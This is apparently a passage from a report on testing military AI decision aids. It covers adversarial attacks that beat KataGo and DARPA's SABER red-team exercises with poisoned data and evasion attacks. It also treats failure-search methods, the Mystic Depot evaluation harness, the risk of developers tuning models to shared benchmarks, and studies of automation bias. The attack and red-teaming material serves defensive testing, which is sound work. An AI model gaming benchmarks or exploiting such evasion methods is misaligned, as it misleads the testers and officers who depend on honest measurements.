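The 91 percent came from a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. That attacker needed only 6 percent of the computing power used for KataGo. Most of the other attackers used variations on the ring. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker won 81 percent using less than 5 percent of KataGo's computing power. The remaining defense replaced KataGo's image-style network with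 a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks. Retraining helped, since attackers won less often when KataGo searched more deeply, but Tseng and colleagues found no defense that held against new attackers.

None of these win rates applies to war. The Go attacker practiced against an unchanging copy of its target and got a clear result after each game. A wartime enemy gets a few unclear results and may face a different version of the aid next month. A Go program also makes its own moves, whereas an officer can reject an aid's advice. Go is easier to defend in one respect, because the attacker can only place stones or pass, while an enemy in war can also blind a sensor or alter a database.

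It is less clear how much an attacker needs to practice on a copy of the target. When Wang and colleagues used their attacking program unchanged against two superhuman programs it had not practiced against, it won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games. But a Go expert on the team studied the program's games, understood the weakness well enough to adapt the ring strategy, and beat a KataGo bot run by someone else more than 90 percent of the time without computer help.

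### Whether a battlefield enemy would have the access

The National Academies committee found in 2023 that existing research considered attacks requiring "unimpeded access to an underlying AI model", and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) also says that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories with complete control over the data. These are good reasons not to treat laboratory success rates as forecasts.

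Some attacks depend on access to the model much more than others. An enemy needs no access to hang a net, build a decoy, jam a link or plant a false report. The committee says attackers may also develop an attack on a more accessible model and use it on the protected one. Intruders can also gain access through ordinary software flaws, which the committee expects to remain a primary route to AI components.

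DARPA set up SABER to replace this argument with measurements. The 24-month program pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI systems in realistic field exercises. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) identifies eight points where the team might strike, from the scenes that supply training data to the feeds a finished model receives. The team can combine physical tricks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. The exercises are split into two series of four experiments each, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and the other with a drone.

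The program scores the red team's effectiveness as:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 8 kilometers per hour, so P is 0.4, and T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the team then halves the time and cost, R rises to 3.75, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. That 50 percent gain would exceed the program's final goal of 40 percent over the baseline. Readers of any future results should therefore ask for P, T and C separately.

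SABER is relevant to the access objection because its experiments will give the red team different levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team will also test poisoned data pipelines, and its score will take account of decisions by a human supervising the system. But SABER tests vehicles and drones rather than decision aids, and it excludes language models. DARPA must approve any publication, so the most useful results may stay secret.

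Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA awarded the defense company BAE Systems $3.9 million in February to develop attack techniques and tools for the SABER program. DARPA's *SABER* program page gives no exercise results. It says attacks on AI have not yet been practically demonstrated in operational settings, but it also says the Pentagon has limited ability to test deployed systems for them, so the lack of demonstrated attacks is only weak reassurance.

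Until such results appear, testers can report an aid's losses separately for each level of access. The loss to an enemy with no copy of the model is more relevant when the enemy is an irregular force with nets and decoys. The white-box figure indicates how much the aid could lose after a leak or a successful intrusion. If an aid is built on a commercial language model, testers should assume the enemy has at least some opportunity to practice, because it may be able to use a closely related public version.

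## How independent testers look for failures

An independent tester has to estimate how often a decision aid fails in ordinary use and also hunt for the rare failure that an enemy would exploit. Both jobs take time, and the developer and the future users usually want the aid to pass quickly. A workable procedure has eight steps:

1. State the mission and the harm that each kind of error would do.
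2. List the conditions in which people will use the aid.
3. Withhold test data from the developer.
4. Test combinations of conditions.
5. Search for failures, using each result to choose the next trial.
6. Let a red team attack the aid and change its methods as it learns.
7. Have the developer repair the faults.
8. Retest the repaired aid on fresh cases.

Testers often have to return to earlier steps. For instance, if a red team hides a launcher by smearing it with mud, testers add mud to the list of conditions in step 2.

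### Errors, harms and conditions

Suppose an aid looks for missile launchers and recommends weapons to hit them. It could miss a launcher, mistake a farm truck for one, recommend a bomb whose blast would reach a nearby house, or list a school as a barracks. The commander who will use the aid should rank these harms before the test, because afterward people may be tempted to play down whichever error turned out to be common.

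The Department of Defense's main rules for operational testing of AI are in its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Under the manual, a "mission-based risk assessment" informs how much testing a system gets, and testers must evaluate the consequences of its errors. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, so testers need some way to set priorities.

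The list of conditions can come from weather records, intelligence about the enemy and interviews with the aid's future users. For the launcher, it might contain ten factors with three levels each:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | desert | forest | town |
| Weather | clear | rain | snow |
| Light | day | dusk | night |
| Sensor | video | infrared | radar |
| Viewing angle | slanted | steep | overhead |
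| Concealment | none | net | branches |
| Decoys nearby | none | one | five |
| Lost feeds | none | radio | satellite |
| Age of database record | one month | one year | ten years |
| Time to decide | one minute | ten minutes | one hour |

The manual also requires the program's test strategy to include data cards, which describe how the developer collected and processed the data, and model cards, which describe the model's abilities and limits. A tester can compare these cards with the list of conditions. If the data card lists no images of snow, for example, the tester could start by testing the system in snow.

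### The independent test set

The manual adds an independent test set to the developer's usual training, validation and test sets. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both can check the finished model in the same way. The independent test set has no items in common with the other three, and the developer never sees it.

Testers see much more than the developer does. The program manager must give them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which they need to tell which cases would be new to the model. The program manager and the testers also set up a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data, and the testers do not share the independent set.

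The set has to represent real operations and draw on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defense planning. It must allow for false or faulty inputs. Some cases should resemble the training data, while others should be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in that data. Under the manual, the set can use real data, synthetic data or a mixture, and is expected to grow over time.

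Testers should report the familiar and unfamiliar cases separately. Suppose an aid is right on 95 percent of familiar cases and 55 percent of unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of the test set is unfamiliar, the overall score is 87 percent. If half is unfamiliar, the score falls to 75 percent, although the aid hasn't changed. A single score therefore depends heavily on the mix the tester chose.

An independent test set can share no items with the developer's data and still be too similar to it for a fair test. Two frames a drone records one second apart are different items but nearly the same picture. If one is in the training data and the other in the independent set, a model can score well by memorizing the scene. Testers can avoid this by collecting the independent images on different flights, in different places and in different months.

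The manual suggests two ways to judge whether a test set is adequate: measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether the test data include the combinations of features that occur in real operations. The ten factors above form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, for a total of 405 combinations. If 380 of them can occur in the field and the test set contains 304 of those, it covers 80 percent.

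The manual sets no minimum for either measure, and raising one can lower the other. Arctic images, for example, would differ greatly from desert training data but add little to a test of an aid meant for the Gulf. Testers have to show that the unfamiliar cases are relevant to the mission.

### What the Pentagon's rules leave out

The manual took effect on December 9, 2024. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as image recognizers usually do. It does not apply to generative AI, which includes the language models that draft plans and summarize reports, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It also excludes "other advanced types of AI". The department said it would update the manual when test procedures for these systems matured.

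That update had not appeared by July 2026. The official list from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave the manual its original date and showed no changes. The manual's rules therefore cover an aid's launcher detector but not the language model that turns the detections into a recommendation. The language model is still subject to operational testing under a separate, general instruction, but its testers have no equivalent set of procedures to follow. The exclusion also fits poorly with a later passage in the manual that requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

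The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook covers the earlier stage, developmental testing. It gives government test teams advice, whereas much of the manual consists of requirements. Its treatment of reinforcement learning is incomplete, and like the manual, it has a gap in its coverage of generative AI. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the guidebook under February 27, 2025, and shows no later edition in its entries up to April 2026.

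Both documents say that nobody can test every case. The guidebook gives several reasons, including that a small change in the input can alter a model's output and that models have too many parameters to examine one by one. It recommends that testers join a project early and make sure its requirements are testable. For example, they could replace "The aid shall help commanders choose good targets," which is not testable, with "The aid shall find 90 percent of launchers under nets, with at most one false alarm for each launcher found." Early involvement can compromise a tester's independence, though, so the people who help write the requirements should not hold the independent test set.

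The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a whole class of inputs at once. For a small enough model, an engineer might prove that no brightness change of up to 5 percent would alter the label on a given image, which testing a sample of brightness levels couldn't establish. But the proof would cover only that image and that kind of change. Engineers could also prove that the software never forwards a target inside a listed no-strike area, but that proof wouldn't cover a school missing from the list.

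### Covering combinations of conditions

Ten factors with three levels each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At ten minutes each, staging them all would take more than a year of round-the-clock work. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every combination of levels for any few factors, usually two or three, occur at least once. In pairwise testing, every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor.

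Fifteen tests cover all the pairs in this example. The tester puts the ten factors into four groups. In the first nine tests, all the factors in a group take the same level, which the table shows as 1, 2 or 3. In the last six, each factor in a group takes its own level, so "132" means the group's three factors take levels 1, 3 and 2.

| Group | Tests 1 to 9 | Tests 10 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, weather, light | 1 1 1 2 2 2 3 3 3 | 123 132 213 231 312 321 |
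| Sensor, angle, concealment | 1 2 3 1 2 3 1 2 3 | 123 132 213 231 312 321 |
| Decoys, lost feeds | 1 2 3 2 3 1 3 1 2 | 12 13 21 23 31 32 |
| Record age, time to decide | 1 2 3 3 1 2 2 3 1 | 12 13 21 23 31 32 |

The first nine tests cover all nine combinations of any two factors from different groups. For two factors from the same group, those tests cover only combinations of equal levels, such as desert with clear weather, and the last six tests cover the unequal ones, such as desert with rain. Some combinations may be impossible or too rare to matter, such as snow in a particular desert. Removing them can also remove other pairs that the same test covered, so the tester may need an extra test or two.

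Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Any three of these factors have 27 combinations of levels, so 15 tests can include at most 15 of them. Suppose the aid recommends striking a decoy only when it is night, the ground is forest and the radio feed has failed. Every pair of those conditions would occur somewhere in the 15 tests, but all three might never occur together. Testers should cover every three-way combination of the factors they think most likely to interact, such as decoys and lost feeds.

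One image per combination is also too few to test an AI model. Ordinary software usually gives the same answer under the same relevant conditions, but a detector may fail on only some images from a snowy forest. If it fails on 10 percent of them, a test with one image will miss the problem 90 percent of the time, while a test with 20 independent images will miss it about 12 percent of the time. Testing 15 combinations with 20 images each takes 300 images, which is still manageable.

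### Searching for failures

Combinatorial testing depends on testers choosing the right factors. Fuzz testing helps to find the ones they missed by feeding the software random and unexpected inputs. A tester might send the launcher aid a video file that breaks off halfway, a report dated next year, or coordinates with latitude and longitude swapped. Wrong answers are harder to spot than crashes, because a detector may label pure noise as an object with high confidence. The tester therefore needs rules that the output must always obey, for example that no target lies outside the map and that the screen shows when a feed has failed.

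Differential testing compares similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. This saves testers from having to label all the data first. A tester could run an old and a new detector on 10,000 unlabeled images and ask analysts to examine only the images on which the detectors disagree.

This comparison misses errors that both systems make. Suppose two detectors each label 10,000 images as "launcher" or "not a launcher". Each is wrong on 500 images, and 400 of those are the same for both. The detectors disagree on just 200 images. Analysts who check those will find 100 errors by each detector, but not the 400 shared ones. Detectors trained on the same desert images will probably share many errors in snow. The comparison is more useful when the systems have different training data and different sources.

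Guided failure search uses each result to choose the next trial. Suppose the aid flags objects that score above 0.8. A launcher scores 0.95 in the open, 0.88 under a net and 0.82 under a net at dusk. A test that counts only hits and misses would record three successes, but a guided search uses the falling score to select more nets in poorer light until the score drops below 0.8. The search can get stuck on small variations of one idea, so testers should start it several times from very different conditions.

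Adaptive stress testing is a version of this method that engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software. It runs in a simulation, where a search program controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise, weather and the movements of other vehicles. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. In its basic form, it tries to:

maximize log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the run ends in failure

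Here x₁ to x_T are the disturbances at each step of the run, and p is the probability of each, given what has already happened. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Suppose the aid fails if three feeds break down, each with a 10 percent chance, or if snow (5 percent) coincides with an outdated record (20 percent). If these events are independent, the three breakdowns have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, and the snow and outdated record have a combined probability of 1 in 100. The search should report the second combination, and the developer should probably fix that failure first.

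This objective suits accidents better than attacks. Three feeds rarely fail together by chance, but an enemy with the right jammers can cut all three at a critical moment. When testers search for attacks, they should replace the probability of each disturbance with the effort and resources an enemy would need to cause it.

Estimating how often an aid will fail in the field takes a separate random sample, because a guided search favors conditions likely to cause failures. If a search finds 40 failures in 1,000 trials, that doesn't mean the aid will fail in 4 percent of field uses.

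### Letting a red team adapt

Search programs try variations that people specify. A red team can also telephone the headquarters with a false report or notice that the analysts change shift at midnight. The manual covers attacks on AI under live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives enemy action. These tests must include poisoned data, attempts to evade the model, repeated queries and the extraction of information.

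Before the attacks begin, the team and the testers should agree on a written threat model and what is off limits. They also measure how the aid performs without attacks, for comparison. The red team should start with the least access and get more later, because it can't forget what it has learned from a copy of the model. Ordinary users should operate the aid without knowing when the attacks will come.

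After each round, the red team learns only what the enemy would learn about the results. An irregular force might see only which of its trucks were bombed, while a more capable enemy might also intercept messages explaining why. The team then changes its methods and tries again. It should log every attempt, including the failures, because the effort required for a successful attack includes the failed attempts that led to it.

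No search can prove that an aid has no weaknesses left, so the red team needs some other way to decide when to stop. It may stop early if it finds a fault serious enough to send the aid back to the developer. Otherwise, a reasonable rule is to continue until the team has spent at least as much time and money as the threat model assumes the enemy has, and then check whether it is still finding new kinds of failure.

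A formula by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of the chance that a team's next successful attack will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds the team has seen exactly once by the total number of successful attacks. If the team has made 40 successful attacks of 12 kinds, and six of those kinds have occurred only once, the chance is about 6/40, or 15 percent, so it is too early to stop testing. The estimate assumes that the team keeps choosing its attacks in the same way, so an enemy who chooses them differently could find new kinds more often.

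Resistance to known attacks is a poor reason to stop testing. The retrained Go programs blocked the old attack but lost to new ones. A deadline is no better a reason, but testing will often stop because of one. GAO reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy seeks to prioritize speed. If testers write down their stopping rule before the attacks begin, they can at least show later which part of the search they cut short to meet the schedule.

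### Repairing and retesting

A developer can repair a fault by retraining the model, changing the software around it, improving the on-screen warnings or forbidding some uses. Retraining needs the most careful retest. The manual warns that training on the same data more than once can produce different models, so the repaired model may have lost abilities the developer meant to keep.

After a repair, the tester should rerun the cases that failed, to see whether the repair worked, and a sample of those that passed, to see whether it broke anything. But the developer may have seen the failed cases while making the repair, so they no longer give independent evidence. The tester therefore also needs new cases, including some that closely resemble the old failures. For example, if a model has learned to recognize one camouflage net, the tester should try other nets too. The red team should also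 attack again, using some methods it has kept from the developer.

Suppose the repaired aid passes 300 fresh, independent trials without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

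If an aid passes all 300 trials, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent, because an aid that failed 1 percent of the time would have only a 4.9 percent chance of passing them all. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent. When no trials fail, the limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 clean trials. A commander might accept one missed launcher in 100 but not one bombed school, which is one reason to rank the harms first.

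The trials have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight are close to a single trial. If a tester runs ten small variations on each of 30 scenes, and the variations on a scene always pass or fail together, the test has only 30 independent trials and the limit is about 9.5 percent.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions the tester sampled. If six of the 300 trials took place in snow, the overall result is weak evidence of how the aid would perform in a winter campaign, because six trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate in snow of up to 39 percent.

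Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose a developer submits ten versions in turn, each of which fails 1 percent of the time, and the tester runs 300 fresh trials on each. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 40 percent. A test report should therefore state how many versions failed before the one that passed.

Trials on a random mix of cases don't show how often an adaptive opponent could succeed, because the opponent won't keep to that mix. Testers need to report the results of trials without an attack side by side with the red team's results. An average of the two wouldn't measure performance in ordinary use or under attack.

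### Scoring advice that has no single right answer

Everything so far assumes that testers can recognize a failure, which is often hard when an aid recommends a course of action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

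Some parts of a plan have right answers, and testers should check those first. A plan fails if the aircraft don't have enough fuel to return, if it puts a unit in two places at once, or if it relies on a report that doesn't exist. Software can check many of these. Such checks might have caught the AI-generated Air Force plans that failed to account for the weather.

The tester can also change the question and see whether the answer changes as it should. Renaming a friendly unit shouldn't affect the plan, but destroying the only bridge on the route should. This method works without an answer key and can expose an aid that ignores important facts or reacts to trivial ones, though an aid could pass every such check and still recommend mediocre plans.

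To assess the overall quality of an aid's plans, testers need expert judges to compare them with plans by human staffs without knowing which is which. The tester may have to put all the plans into the same format first, because judges might recognize a language model's style. Testers also need many comparisons, even when the judges' preference seems clear. If judges prefer the aid's plan in 60 cases out of 100, the true rate at which they prefer it could plausibly be from about 50 to 70 percent, so the aid may be no better than the staff.

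Testers should also measure how much the judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two officers each approve 70 of 100 plans and give the same verdict on 80. If each had approved 70 percent of plans at random, they would have agreed on about 58. The officers therefore achieved (80 − 58)/(100 − 58), or about 52 percent, of the possible agreement beyond chance. If that share is low, the tester should define "good plan" more precisely before scoring any aid. Sometimes the officers will still disagree because they have different views of acceptable risk, and then the report should include both verdicts.

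An aid that produces 99 excellent plans and one that would bomb a hospital may well score higher on average than a cautious human staff. Judges should therefore record serious errors separately from overall quality. A second language model could do some of the judging cheaply, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first, so human experts should check a random sample of its verdicts.

### Mystic Depot

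On March 11, 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common system to test AI. They named the effort Mystic Depot. They wanted an evaluation harness and a set of government benchmarks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). An evaluation harness is software that gives a model tasks, records and scores its answers, and reports the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them.

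The harness would have to work with any company's AI, on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers cut off from outside networks. It would simulate communications failures that testers could repeat exactly. A tester could, for instance, cut the launcher aid's radio feed at the same second for an old and a new model and compare their recommendations. The harness would also run "adversarial prompts and attack patterns" automatically. Rechecking known attacks after every update would then take much less work, but finding new ones would still require a red team.

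The benchmarks would address part of the scoring problem. ExecutiveGov reports that companies had to explain how they would identify the abilities a mission needs, divide them into measurable tasks and set clear scoring criteria. They would use open models to establish a baseline, which is useful because an expensive aid that scores 70 percent has added very little if a free model scores 68 percent on the same tasks.

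The benchmarks also had to resist gaming, which conflicts somewhat with the plan to use the same harness across many programs. Companies that repeatedly run their models against the same tasks can tune the models to those tasks, even if they never see the answers. The government could limit the number of attempts, replace old tasks regularly and keep some tasks out of the shared system. Withholding tasks would preserve something like the manual's independent test set.

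The journalist Michael Peck reports that the notice also called for tests of whether people and AI together achieve better results than either does alone. The harness would let experts compare workload, usability and mission performance in all three cases. Most model benchmarks, by contrast, leave out the user.

Companies had until March 24 to respond, less than two weeks after the notice. Neither the government nor any company appears to have announced an award or a test result since. Mystic Depot is evidence of what officials thought their existing tests lacked, particularly for new models that arrive faster than testers can examine them, but no public evidence yet shows that the harness works.

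## Whether operators notice wrong advice

The tests described so far measure the aid's performance, but an officer can overrule the aid. A careful officer with a poor aid may make fewer wrong decisions than a hurried officer with a good one, so testers also need to measure the decisions officers make with the aid. The Department of Defense's operational testing manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict the system's behavior, even outside its expected performance range, and whether they recognize and react to unexpected behavior, but it sets no pass mark for either.

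Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, leads officers to accept more wrong advice. Officers also reject more correct advice when they have algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to follow a machine.

Accepting wrong advice doesn't always make the decision worse. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines users as over-reliant when they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. If an officer would have misidentified a farm truck without the aid, the aid's wrong label didn't make the decision worse. Testers therefore need to know how well officers perform without the aid.

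### Team accuracy

Suppose an aid is right in a share a of cases. Officers reject a share f of its right advice and correct a share c of its wrong advice. Together they are right in this share of cases:

team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The term a(1 − f) is the share of cases in which the advice is right and officers accept it, and (1 − a)c is the share in which the advice is wrong and officers correct it. If there are more than two possible answers, an officer who rejects wrong advice can still choose another wrong answer, so c should include only cases that end with the right answer.

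In a hypothetical example, officers reject 5 percent of correct advice, and an officer working alone is correct 80 percent of the time. The table shows team accuracy for three values of c.

| Aid's accuracy | Officers correct 10% of wrong advice | Officers correct 30% | Officers correct 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 60% | 61% | 69% | 81% |

With an aid that is 90 percent accurate, officers who correct 30 percent of its errors do better than they would alone but slightly worse than the aid would alone, because in every 100 cases they fix three errors and overturn four or five correct answers. If the aid's accuracy drops to 60 percent in the field, the team's accuracy falls to 69 percent, which is worse than the officers would do without the aid. The aid improves the officers' accuracy only if it is itself more than about 77 percent accurate.

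The formula treats f and c as fixed, but people adjust to the aid they have. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in later work on military cadets, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If snow cut an excellent aid's accuracy to 60 percent, a staff used to its normal performance might therefore correct only 10 percent of its errors, and the team would be right 61 percent of the time.

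### Trials with inserted errors

To measure c, testers need cases in which they know the advice is wrong. Hunter and colleagues propose the "reliance drill", in which an investigator puts deliberate mistakes into an AI system's advice and records whether the user catches them. They recommend a dedicated training environment for military operators, because a false alert during real operations could kill someone. They also suggest long sessions that require the same sustained attention as a real watch, with mistakes that range from an overstated minor signal to a potentially lethal error. They present no results from such drills.

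For the launcher aid, a tester might ask 20 officers to judge 50 sites each with the aid and a similar set without it. The tester picks at random which sites get wrong advice, and tells the officers that the aid can be wrong but not where or how often. Officers get one minute for some sites and ten for others. They can open the original video and the database record, so an alert officer could find each error. Mistakes found in earlier failure searches make a better test than absurd ones, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake, which almost anyone would catch.

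The tester also has to choose how often the aid is wrong. If 10 percent of the advice is wrong, the 1,000 judgments include 100 errors. Suppose officers correct 30 of them. The true correction rate could plausibly be from 21 to 39 percent, and the real uncertainty is larger because each officer sees only five errors. Making half the advice wrong would provide more data, but it might teach officers to distrust the aid.

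Placing errors at random can make officers look better at catching them than they are. A real aid often fails on the sites that people also find hard, such as a launcher under a good camouflage net, so testers should include some errors that the aid made itself. They should also delete a few real launchers from the aid's list to see whether officers notice that they are missing.

### People who changed their answers

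*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft with partly or fully hidden features, in 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

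Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Since random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice rose from 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, but both the time limit and the amount hidden varied, so this doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

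These rates measure reliance rather than error, because they include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants also got only 53 percent of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 50 percent, so it was reasonable for them to follow an aid that might be more accurate.

People remained susceptible to bad advice when the simulated stakes were higher. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), civilian participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as containing enemies or allied civilians, then tried to recall how one image had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said it was fallible.

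| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The participants could not look at the marking again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident to begin with. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military threat detection, so their figures are weak evidence of how often an analyst with a video to replay would reverse an answer. The figures do show that people who get no feedback can fail to notice that advice is completely random.

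Both experiments may understate automation bias in one respect, because participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. Maven's yellow box appears on the image before the analyst has formed a view.

### West Point cadets

There is much less evidence from military personnel. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

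In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, rejecting right advice in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. This finding is doubtful. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent ≈ 519). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was right from the start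 would count as rejecting right advice. If cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, such cases would account for about 200 of the 229 recorded rejections. The 8.3 percent figure also doesn't mean that cadets corrected the other 91.7 percent of errors, because some cadets started with the same wrong answer as the aid.

The reviews and civilian studies don't settle whether under-reliance or over-reliance is more common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more common across many systems, but also a study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a legal study, people who used an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and gained more accuracy from its right advice than they lost by accepting its wrong advice.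 The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement they checked. By the team-accuracy formula, accepting most advice improves accuracy when the aid has that advantage, but a military aid used outside its tested conditions may not be more accurate than its operator.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot air-defense battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

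The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, the battery destroyed the Tornado three minutes after the system classified it. The site adds that the system's programmed criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. The British Board of Inquiry, as summarized in Hansard (2004), Parliament's official record, found that the battery had followed its self-defense rules of engagement. The board also blamed the broad criteria and the failure of the Tornado's identification system, which answers coded radio queries to show that an aircraft is friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) says that the British report also listed firing doctrine and training as factors, and that the identification system had appeared to the jet's crew to be working.

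Fox News reports that Patriot batteries also shot down an American fighter in the same war, killing its pilot, and wrongly tracked another, which then bombed a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, examined Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews's report on the panel's summary, the board concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticized poor identification of aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

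Giving operators a greater role would probably have helped only if they also had better information. The Tornado's crew couldn't see that their identification signal had failed. The Patriot's operators saw a missile symbol and no friendly signal, and their rules allowed them to fire. Testing the radar's classifier alone would not have revealed this combination. Testers would have needed a trial in which a friendly aircraft with a dead transmitter flew toward a real crew under time pressure. The shootdowns can't be used to estimate c because the public findings don't include how many wrong classifications Patriot crews caught.

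Operators can also reject correct advice. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. If so, a rule to trust the machine less would have made that error more likely.

### Training, explanations and displayed confidence

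Training is the usual official remedy. An American-led declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges them to train users to reduce the risk of automation bias. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend training, and warn that officers who repeatedly defer to an aid may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. They would then be less accurate when working alone and would correct a smaller share of the aid's errors.

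The West Point results fit the idea that training helps, but they don't isolate its effect. The cadets were much better at the aircraft task than the public, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but it couldn't separate the effect of West Point's training from the effect of whom West Point admits. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance if it moves people from no knowledge to a little. This is still a guess, because they compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

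A better test would randomly assign some officers to training, then give all of them advice with errors inserted. Hunter and colleagues outline a similar trial with at least 150 medical students, in which one group would practice deciding when to rely on advice and get feedback. They would also compare the groups' overall scores, because people who are fooled during practice may start rejecting good advice.

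*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong. For example, an aid that mistakes a truck for a launcher might list the truck's long bed and its position under trees as evidence, which makes the error look well supported.

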